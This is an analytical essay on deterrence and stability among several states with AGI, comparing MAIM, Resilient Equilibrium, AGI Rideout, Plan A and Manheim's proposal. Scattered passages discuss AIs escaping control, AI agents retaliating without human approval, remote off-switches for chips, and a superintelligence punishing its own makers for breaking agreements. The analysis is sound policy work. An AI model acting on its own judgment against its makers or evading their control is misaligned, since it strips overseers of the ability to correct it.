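Herd's argument holds only if the AGI stays obedient while it redesigns itself, its owner keeps the work secret, and a lead in intelligence produces a weapon that defeats every rival, including those with nuclear weapons. Herd at first accepted that there were good arguments against the outcome being inevitable, but revised the post after readers responded. In the revised version, Herd argues that disaster seems so inevitable if AGI spreads that the first groups to control it will probably try to stop others from getting it, despite the risks. Herd also allows that a handful of governments with superintelligence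 could coexist for a while, though not indefinitely unless they found new ways to cooperate.

### What the replies got right

One commenter saw a conflict between the second and fourth steps. If a single attack can defeat everybody, the first owner of an AGI could have used one to stop the others. If that was too difficult, a later attack should fail too. Herd replied that a cautious owner might hold back from a bloody attack that a more ruthless one would carry out later. This explains why somebody might attack later, but not why the attack would still work. By then, the attacker's rivals could use AGI to defend themselves, which the first owner's rivals could not.

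Another commenter thought that more players would make the world safer, because those who wanted peace would outnumber any attacker and could watch for secret projects and retaliate together. Herd answered that outnumbering an attacker doesn't help much if the attack is too subtle for anyone to notice in time, and that an AGI with its own factories would not need allies. But Herd agreed that universal surveillance might prevent such attacks indefinitely, and that recreating some form of mutual assured destruction could work.

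A third reply was that every leader would have superhuman advice, so if a race to strike first would ruin everyone, the AGIs would identify the danger and propose a better arrangement. Such advice would help leaders who misunderstood their situation, but it would not solve the commitment problem, because it can't make a rival's promises binding. An honest AGI might even advise its owner that striking first was the safest choice.

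Much therefore depends on whether attack is easier than defence. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* (2025) finds that this varies by field and remains uncertain overall. It suggests that attackers might have an advantage because defenders have to obey laws that attackers can ignore, and because an attacker may need to win in only one field. The first problem is smaller between governments, which write their own laws, but the second remains. *AI and the Probability of Conflict* works through scenarios involving a "Hegemon" and a "Challenger" and reaches the more hopeful conclusion that aligned AGI would not greatly increase the chance of conflict. However, its scenarios involve only two countries, so they can't show what would happen among nine.

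Fearon, in an essay for Perry World House, raises the same practical difficulty as Mazarr, that factories and armed forces would need time to turn even a brilliant design into a usable weapon. Herd answers that robots will do the building. If so, a secret bid for dominance depends on robotics as well as AI, and a state would have to hide an industrial programme rather than a few files.

### What could a state retaliate with?

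A second strike in a world with AGI doesn't have to be nuclear. But a weapon deters only if it can survive the first attack and the attacker knows about it beforehand and believes its owner would use it. It also helps if the attacker can tell who is retaliating and why. The ratings below are rough judgements.

| Means of retaliation | Would it survive? | Would its origin be clear? | Would the threat be credible? |
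|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear forces | Probably | Yes, if delivered by missile | Yes, if national survival is at stake |
| Dispersed computing power and AI agents | Copies would, but perhaps with few chips | Often not | Hard to demonstrate |
| Biological weapons | Probably | Often not | Doubtful, because disease spreads |
| Cyberweapons | Only until the target fixes the flaw | Often not | Mainly for limited damage |

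Nuclear forces would be the most reliable deterrent among states with AGI. Fearon points to North Korea, which has about 2% of China's population and a tiny economy but is still too dangerous for any great power to invade. He compares a conflict between nuclear powers to an auction in which each side bids by accepting some risk of nuclear war, and AGI could make a state far stronger without making it willing to accept more risk. Fearon adds that if submarines could no longer hide in the oceans, Russia could move missile submarines into Lake Baikal and the United States could use Lake Superior.

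Goldstein and Salib describe more desperate options. A weak state could threaten to detonate a large nuclear stockpile on its own territory, which might bring on nuclear winter without any missile having to get through. Or it could build a system that launches automatically unless it keeps receiving a coded signal to hold fire. Such devices would be hard to disarm, but each could fail. If nine states had them and each had a 0.5% chance a year of firing by mistake, the chance that at least one would fire would be about 4.4% a year.

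States can't use nuclear weapons to punish a secret project they haven't detected, so these weapons would not prevent the early stages of Herd's scenario. They would make the last stage much more dangerous, because the attacker would have to disarm every nuclear power, including those without AGI. The Lowy Institute's *Nuclear fallacy* is more pessimistic. It treats the race to AGI as winner-takes-all and argues that nuclear deterrence won't restrain states that consider losing their sovereignty worse than nuclear war. That could explain why states would risk nuclear war, but a state that can still retaliate is unlikely to lose its sovereignty just because a rival reaches AGI first.

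A state could also store copies of its AGI in many places and instruct them to retaliate after an attack. The attacker would probably fail to find them all, but a stored copy can do nothing without chips to run on. If a state runs 100,000 copies and an attack destroys 95% of its chips, it can still run 5,000. That might be enough to do serious damage through hacking, but not to keep up with the attacker's research. Proving beforehand what the copies could do would help a rival defend against them. Hiding them in the rival's networks would look like preparation for an attack, and letting them retaliate without human approval would create a new way for a war to start by accident.

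Biological weapons are easy to hide in a small laboratory, but a contagious disease could spread back to the country that released it. Fearon doubts that AGI could easily design a disease that harmed only a chosen population. International law also bans these weapons, so a government could not announce the threat, and a threat can't deter adversaries who don't know about it.

Cyberweapons are the least dependable deterrent, since a rival with AGI might find and fix the flaws they rely on. Fearon thinks they could still discourage war a little. If every government suspects that somebody has penetrated its military networks, none can be sure that its attack would work. That restraint would disappear if one state could clean its own networks while disabling everyone else's.

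### From one pair to 36

Two states form one pair, and n states form n(n − 1)/2, so nine states form 36. If deterrence has a 1% chance of breaking down in each pair each year, independently of the others, the chance of at least one breakdown among k pairs in a given year is 1 − 0.99^k.

| States | Pairs | At least one breakdown in a year | In ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1% | 10% |
| 3 | 3 | 3% | 26% |
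| 5 | 10 | 10% | 63% |
| 9 | 36 | 30% | 97% |

The world has had nine nuclear-armed states since North Korea's first test in 2006. If each of their 36 pairs had a 1% risk of nuclear war each year, the chance of getting through the following 20 years without one would have been less than 0.1%. The average risk must have been much lower, partly because most pairs, such as Britain and France, have little to fight about. If only five pairs were hostile enough to have a 1% risk, the total would be about 5% a year.

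AGI could make pairs of friendly states matter more. In Herd's scenario, the attacker wants to eliminate every possible rival, even those it has no quarrel with. Counting states then makes more sense than counting pairs when estimating the risk. If each of nine states had a 1% chance of attempting such an attack in a given year, the chance that at least one tried would be about 9%.

The table also simplifies by treating the risk to each pair as independent. A discovery that exposed missile submarines, or a fault in a model that several governments used, would endanger many pairs at once. Shared causes like these make the chance of at least one breakdown lower than the table shows, but they make several breakdowns at once more likely. In the extreme case, all 36 pairs would fail together in one year out of 100, and none would fail in the other 99.

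The pairs also affect one another, because an attack on one state might bring retaliation from others, as one commenter hoped. Fear of a coalition might reduce the risk, but for nine states to be as safe as two, each pair's risk would have to fall 36-fold, from 1% to about 0.03%, which is a lot to expect.

The number of states that control AGI could also grow past nine. *Would concentration of power be bad, given offense-dominant weapons?* argues that the cost of training a given AI system falls quickly, so the longer governments let dangerous AI spread, the more intrusive any later controls must be. A few individuals might eventually be able to build weapons of mass destruction. Fearon considers this a greater danger than AGI-enabled conquest. Threats of retaliation work poorly against a small group with no territory, so governments would have to rely on preventing it from getting such weapons.

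A world of many AGI powers might also be short-lived. *Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity* argues that power can't keep shifting so dramatically between states for long. *Freeing Thucydides* suggests this period could end with one state outgrowing the others, or with states using AI to negotiate and enforce a settlement. AI enforcement could let governments trust promises they otherwise wouldn't, but every state would first have to trust the AI that enforces them.

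### Waltz and Sagan on the spread of nuclear weapons

Political scientists had a similar argument about nuclear weapons. Kenneth Waltz argued in *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons: More May Be Better* (1981) that new nuclear states would behave cautiously, because even a small arsenal makes it obvious how destructive a major war would be. Scott Sagan replied that armed forces, rather than perfectly rational states, would manage the weapons. Armed forces have their own interests and routines, and they make mistakes.

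Sagan tested Waltz's optimism against three requirements for stable deterrence. States must not start a preventive war while a rival is acquiring its weapons, both sides must build forces that can survive an attack, and no one may use the weapons by accident or without authority. AGI makes all three harder to meet. In the Perry World House collection, Karl Mueller notes that a state that had developed AGI might still attack to preserve its lead. It isn't clear what a survivable force would consist of outside the nuclear field. Unlike a warhead in storage, an AGI can act by itself, and it can malfunction or disobey.

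The historical record supports Waltz, since nuclear powers have fought only limited clashes with one another. But that record depends on leaders understanding very well what a nuclear weapon does to a city, and they have no comparable knowledge of what a rival's AGI could do. Waltz also favoured a gradual spread of nuclear weapons over a rapid one, and AGI could spread within months if somebody stole or published a model. Sagan's argument applies to all AGI powers, while Waltz's applies best to those that also have secure nuclear forces.

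### Third parties and alliances

The states with AGI may not be the same as those with nuclear weapons. Russia, for example, has a huge nuclear arsenal but a weak AI industry. If the United States and China agreed to develop AI at the same pace, they might reassure each other and still leave Russia falling behind both. Russia would have no reason to respect a balance that made it steadily weaker, and could use sabotage or nuclear threats to demand a share.

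If South Korea developed AGI, it might struggle to deter attacks on its AI project, since it has no nuclear weapons and depends on American protection. The United States would be more likely to risk nuclear war over an invasion of South Korea than over a cyberattack that crippled the project. An ally that doubted American protection might decide to build its own nuclear weapons.

States with neither AGI nor nuclear weapons could still affect the balance by hosting data centres or supplying parts for chips. They would also suffer from a nuclear winter or an AI that escaped control, despite having little say in the decisions that led to either.

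An attacker is harder to identify when more states have AGI. The victim of an AGI-assisted cyberattack has one obvious suspect if only two states have AGI, but eight if nine states do, not counting private groups. A third party could also disguise an attack to try to make two rivals fight each other. Mueller regards covert attacks as a serious problem for deterrence by punishment, since a state can't credibly threaten retaliation if it may never learn whom to punish.

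Alliances can reduce the number of rival pairs. If nine states formed three solid blocs, there would be three pairs of rivals instead of 36, and the yearly risk in the earlier example would fall from 30% to 3%. But a war between two blocs would involve far more countries, as happened with the European alliances in 1914. A state might also take more risks because it expected its allies to help.

### The Multi-Sovereign AI Deterrence Strategy

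A 2026 proposal, the Multi-Sovereign AI Deterrence Strategy, tries to make a world of many AI powers stable by giving all of them the means to stop dangerous projects. It extends the MAIM idea of Hendrycks and colleagues. States would create an international organisation to control most of the world's advanced computing power and gather it in a few secure sites far from cities. AI research that uses more than a set amount of computing power would take place only there. Members could use the resulting models for approved purposes, under supervision.

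The organisation could cut off a state that broke the rules, first from the best models and eventually from computing power in general. Member states would hold separate enforcement powers in case somebody captured the organisation or it abused its position. A large minority, perhaps 30% of members, could switch off computing equipment remotely. As a last resort, a single state could attack the sites with missiles.

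This would ease some of the problems of a world with many separate AGIs. States would have fewer places to watch, and none would have to keep up with eight secret programmes. A small country would also gain some power to stop a dangerous project. Under MAIM, that power belongs mainly to states with strong cyber forces or missiles.

The off-switch would be hard to design. If 30% of members could trigger it, three states in a ten-member organisation could threaten to shut down everyone's AI unless they got their way. Raising the threshold would make such blackmail harder, but would also make it easier for a group of states to protect a dangerous project by refusing to vote against it. Somebody might also hack the switch to disable it or to turn off a rival's computers. If almost all the world's advanced AI were at a few sites, whoever seized the sites would gain enormous power, at least until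 another member destroyed them.

Hidden chips are another weakness. By the proposal's estimate, better methods increase what developers can get from the same hardware roughly tenfold each year. At that rate, after two years, a state that had secretly kept 1% of the world's chips could do as much with them as the whole world can do with all its chips today. The organisation would still be far ahead, because it would have 99 times as many chips and improving methods of its own. That lead might be enough to prevent domination, but not to prevent a small secret project from building a biological weapon.

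The hardest part is getting the United States and China to join, since both would have to give up control of their most valuable technology. The proposal relies on France, Britain and other European countries to form a coalition first and pressure the rest. They would warn that developing certain kinds of AI outside a cooperative system could bring escalating responses, starting with trade restrictions and possibly ending with missile strikes. Its author suggests that the United States would be unlikely to respond to such a strike with nuclear weapons, because Ukraine has hit targets inside Russia without provoking a nuclear response. But Ukraine was defending itself in a war that Russia had started, whereas France would be attacking an ally in peacetime. The author is also unsure whether the approach would do more good than harm.

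## Should AI projects be left open to attack or protected from it?

The threat of sabotage can deter a bid for dominance only while AI projects are easy to attack. *Superintelligence Strategy*, the paper that proposed MAIM, therefore argues that states should leave them exposed. It compares this with the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, in which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to remain vulnerable to each other's missiles. Mazarr thinks Cold War stability came instead from weapons that could survive an attack, so states should disperse and harden their AI systems.

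### What the ABM Treaty limited

The treaty banned any defence of a whole country against long-range missiles, as well as interceptors in space, at sea and on aircraft. Each side could have two sites with up to 100 interceptors each, one around its capital and one around a field of missile silos. A 1974 protocol reduced this to one site. The Soviet Union kept its interceptors around Moscow. The United States defended silos in North Dakota, but shut the site down within months because it cost a great deal and offered little protection.

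Negotiators feared that missile defences would speed up the arms race. If one side could stop 200 warheads, the other had a reason to build 200 more. Defences would also be most useful to a state that struck first, since they would have to stop only the missiles that survived its attack.

In December 2001 the United States gave six months' notice that it would leave the treaty, saying that it needed to defend itself against terrorists and rogue states. It left in June 2002, and Russia responded the next day by abandoning START II, an agreement, never in force, to remove multiple warheads from land-based missiles. There was no rapid build-up, and both countries went on reducing their deployed warheads under agreements signed in 2002 and 2010. But in 2018 President Putin presented several new weapons, including the Poseidon torpedo, as Russia's answer to the American withdrawal. Russia had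 other motives for modernising, but a torpedo that crosses an ocean makes most sense as a way to get around missile defences.

This history gives some support to MAIM, but the treaty left cities exposed while allowing both sides to harden their silos and hide their submarines. The comparison depends on whether a data centre is more like a city or a silo. If it is like a city, something a state would lose by bidding for dominance, exposing it discourages the bid. If it is like a silo, something the state needs to defend itself or retaliate, exposing it invites a first strike. Large data centres can be both, because the same chips can be used to design weapons one week and defend military networks the next.

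A treaty on exposed data centres would also need a much shorter notice period for withdrawal. If research ran ten times as fast, a state could make five years of progress during six months' notice.

### An exposed project

Suppose American intelligence learns that a Chinese company has begun fully automated AI research. Officials think the work could threaten American nuclear forces in about a year.

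If both countries follow MAIM, the United States privately tells Beijing that the project has crossed a red line, and asks it to stop or admit inspectors. Beijing refuses, so American hackers spoil a training run, and diplomats explain who did it and what might come next. China loses perhaps a month of work. It can accept inspections, retaliate against an American project that is just as exposed, or move the research somewhere safer. If the research continues, the United States has to attack something larger, such as the power supply, or abandon its threat.

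Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that other states could treat an attempt to build superintelligence as an act of war. But in this example, the United States can easily act too early. Sabotaging a training run seems low-stakes and reversible, so officials may approve it on evidence that would never justify a missile strike. If the company's work was less dangerous than they thought, the sabotage will give China a good reason to protect all its projects.

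### Resilient Equilibrium

Under Mazarr's alternative, Resilient Equilibrium, the United States and China would formally pledge not to attack each other's AI projects. He accepts that such promises would achieve little between governments that trust each other so little, so he would add cooperation against shared dangers, such as terrorists using AI to make biological weapons. The United States would also avoid using new AI capabilities in ways that suggested it meant to subjugate others.

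The plan also relies on better intelligence. American agencies would track which fields of AI were advancing fastest, work out who was behind attacks and watch for systems escaping control. The United States would keep investing in AI so that it never fell decisively behind.

The plan centres on resilience. Developers would hide, disperse and harden parts of their AI systems, defend them actively and keep spares. The rest of society would improve cybersecurity, protect essential infrastructure and practise running services when systems fail. Mazarr expects AI to cause a series of separate attacks and accidents, many of them caused by small groups. Bombing a rival government's data centres would not prevent these.

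In the imagined case, the United States keeps its pledge. It asks Beijing what the Chinese project is for and offers some information about its own research in return. It also sends more submarines to sea, repairs its military networks and moves chips from commercial work to research. China fears attack less, so it has less reason to hide or rush the project. It might agree to limit the riskiest work.

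But the surest way to keep up with a rival's recursion is to start another one. The two governments would then be less likely to bomb each other's data centres, but both would be running research they might not be able to control. Mazarr concedes that the present calm could end if crossing a single threshold made one side fear strategic defeat. A recursion could be that threshold. A government that believed it was months from defeat might break its pledge, and the hardening would then matter much more than the pledge.

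### AGI Rideout

Frelinger and Mueller published their AGI Rideout strategy at RAND in April 2026. In nuclear planning, riding out an attack means absorbing it before retaliating, instead of launching on warning. Under their strategy, the United States would make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter rivals' AI-enabled weapons. It would focus on avoiding disaster, whatever course AI took, and on keeping its later options open, rather than on winning the race to AGI or slowing it down.

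According to *Analytical Evaluation Report* (2026), an unsigned review, the strategy calls for a National Intelligence Center for AI to monitor rivals and identify dangerous military uses. A new Strategic AI Response Agency would help the country adapt, with coordination through the Pentagon's Strategic Capabilities Office. The strategy would protect key staff as well as buildings.

According to the review, the strategy's case against an all-out race is that too many things have to go right. The United States has to reach AGI first, gain from it quickly, avoid a preventive attack, keep its lead and manage the disruption at home. If each had an independent 80% chance, the chance of all five would be 33%.

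Under Rideout, the United States lets the Chinese project continue while American analysts look for the weapons that the research might produce. If they find signs of a new system for tracking submarines, engineers begin work on decoys and the navy changes its patrols. China gains no disarming strike as long as the countermeasures are ready first. It also has little to gain from a surprise attack on American AI, because the industry has spare capacity in many places.

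The review finds a contradiction in the strategy, which rests on doubt that governments can tell when a rival is close to AGI, yet requires them to notice dangerous applications in time. The objection is fair, especially for cyberweapons, which leave few visible traces, but satellites and undersea drones are easier to spot. Mistakes would also do less harm than under MAIM, because unnecessary decoys waste money, while an unnecessary attack on a data centre could start a war.

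*Analytical Evaluation Report* also argues that the strategy would probably cost more than its proponents suggest. Spare data centres and new agencies cost money, and hardening takes engineers away from research. However, RAND argued in July 2026 that resilience could become a national advantage if damaging AI incidents grew more common. A country that recovered quickly could keep using AI while others were still repairing the damage.

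### Is there anything left to retaliate with?

Both protective strategies fail if the first state with AGI can defeat everyone else completely. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models that case and compares it with a nuclear standoff. Suppose a nuclear first strike succeeds with probability π and wins a prize V. If it fails, the attacker suffers destruction D, and either way it pays I to make the attempt. Striking is worthwhile only if

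V > ((1 − π) × D + I) / π.

The prize has to be larger when retaliation would be more destructive. If π is 0.9, D is 1,000 and I is 10, the prize has to be worth more than about 122. Doubling the destruction, D, to 2,000 raises that to about 233.

D has no such effect in the paper's AGI race. The state that comes second loses everything and can't retaliate, and waiting does not make a global catastrophe less likely, so neither state has a reason to wait, however terrible the possible disaster. *Analytical Evaluation Report* raises a similar worry about Rideout, that a recursion might move so fast that resilience would only postpone defeat.

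The mathematical result depends on assuming that the second state has nothing left. That assumption fails for a state whose submarines can still destroy its rival's cities, and AI seems unlikely to take that ability away soon. This is a stronger argument for protecting nuclear forces than for protecting AI projects, since a state can retaliate with nuclear weapons even after losing all its data centres.

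### What each design risks

The choice looks different depending on what the suspected project really is.

| Situation | If the project is exposed | If the project is protected |
|---|---|---|
| The state is making a bid for dominance | Rivals can delay it | Rivals must rely on their own defences |
| The project is harmless but looks threatening | Rivals may attack it by mistake | Rivals have less to gain by attacking |
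| The developers lose control | Outsiders may be able to stop it | Outsiders would struggle to stop it |
| Thieves want the model | They have an easier target | They have a harder target |

Protecting AI projects from sabotage can make a bid for dominance worth attempting. In the earlier model of MAIM, a successful bid was worth 100 and a failed one −100. If sabotage works 60% of the time, a bid is worth −20 on average. If better protection cuts that rate to 30%, the average rises to 40.

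The usefulness of exposure, though, depends on how good the intelligence behind the attacks is. In the same model, sabotage saves the rival an average of 60 if the bid is real. If only 32% of alarms are real, as in the earlier example with weak evidence, attacking saves an average of about 19 per alarm. With stronger evidence, when 76% are real, it saves about 46. A government that expected to lose 30 from retaliation should therefore attack only when it has the stronger evidence. Exposure makes sense for a project that inspectors can see into, but much less for one that outsiders know only from satellite images and rumours.

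The risk of losing control of an AI also complicates the case for protection. Dispersed data centres and spare capacity help a company recover from an attack, but they also give an escaped AI more computers to run on. A government that hardens its data centres would need a reliable way to shut them down itself.

### Protecting retaliation and exposing research

A state could try to protect whatever it needs to retaliate and expose whatever might let it dominate. It would harden its nuclear forces, its command networks and the AI that defends them. It would keep its largest research clusters within a rival's reach, above ground and far from cities. This approach is closer to the ABM Treaty than exposing all AI would be, because the treaty let both sides protect their weapons.

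However, either country could switch its chips from defence to research. The two countries could limit how many chips each may protect, but they would have to keep lowering the limit as software improved.

Leaving projects open to attack also exposes them to theft, because hackers who can tamper with a model can often steal it too. But if a company shuts hackers out, a rival state may have no way to stop the project except a missile strike. A remote off-switch might avoid both outcomes by letting the rival stop the chips without reading what they contain or blowing up the building.

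AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* recommends a plan built around a similar idea. In its scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race. They delay superintelligence until 2040, make all AI research public and deliberately enter a condition of "mutually assured compute destruction". Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* explains that the two countries would jointly control the supply of new chips, locate all existing ones and put them in data centres that both sides could audit.

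Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, a sympathetic critique, describes how the threat would work. The United States would put almost all its data centres in Mongolia, within China's reach, and China would put its own in Canada. The chips in each country's data centres would need regular encrypted messages from the other country to keep running. Each country would keep some chips in storage, safe from attack.

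In the imagined case, inspectors discover the automated research at a Chinese data centre in Canada. The United States stops sending the messages and, if the chips keep running, destroys the building. China destroys the American data centres in Mongolia in return. Both countries keep their nuclear forces and their stored chips, but lose almost all their working AI.

Both sides might be unwilling to carry out this plan. Forethought points out that fear of retaliation, which stops a state from attacking under MAD, could here stop it from punishing a cheat, because the punisher would lose its own data centres too. Both sides might also have to destroy chip factories and robots to prevent quick rebuilding, and by then those could make up most of the physical economy.

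China would have another reason to hold back. The plan projects that in 2040 China will have 20% of the world's computing power and the United States 35%. But the shares in storage follow the older distribution, with 8% for China and 80% for the United States. If both sides destroyed everything outside storage, China would fall from more than half of America's computing power to a tenth of it. More equal reserves would solve this, but the United States would have to give up most of its advantage.

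Speed is another concern, because the plan pauses software progress but allows the number of chips to grow. Total computing power is about 100 times higher by 2033 and rises about another hundredfold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase makes a recursion about five times faster. A recursion that would have taken a year at the start could take about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040. Inspectors who needed three days to confirm a violation might be in time in 2033 but not in 2040.

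Forethought suggests that AI systems could eventually carry out the attacks without human approval. That would make the threat more believable, but a false alarm could then wreck two economies before anyone checked it. Its other suggestion, that states stop adding chips and let AI improve slowly through software, seems safer because a broken agreement would lead to slower recursive self-improvement. But software improvements leak more easily to secret projects and may produce systems whose reasoning is harder to follow.

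### Letting the AI punish its makers

*Agreement not to defect (alone) can mitigate loss of control risks* (Manheim, 2026) proposes a way to punish cheating without a government attacking anyone. States and companies would publicly agree that anyone who breaks an AI agreement should lose more than they gained. A future superintelligence would enforce the penalty. If it shared human values and learned that its makers had cheated to build it, it could refuse to reward them, or punish them.

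As with threats of sabotage, a larger penalty can make up for doubtful enforcement. If the AI would take away five times what a cheater gained, cheating would lose on average once the chance of punishment exceeded 20%. Hiding the cheating from other countries would not help much, because the AI might learn of it from its own makers' records. Manheim adds that the agreement would be hard to keep out of the AI's training data if people had discussed it widely enough beforehand.

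The proposal needs no inspectors or missiles, but it does need other agreements for the AI to enforce. It also works only if a cheater expects to build an AI that cares about promises made to other people. Governments may prefer an AGI that follows instructions. Manheim considers building one self-defeating because its makers could not trust it, but the Chinese officials in the imagined case might disagree. If they had told their AI to obey them and it always had, they would have little reason to expect it to punish them.
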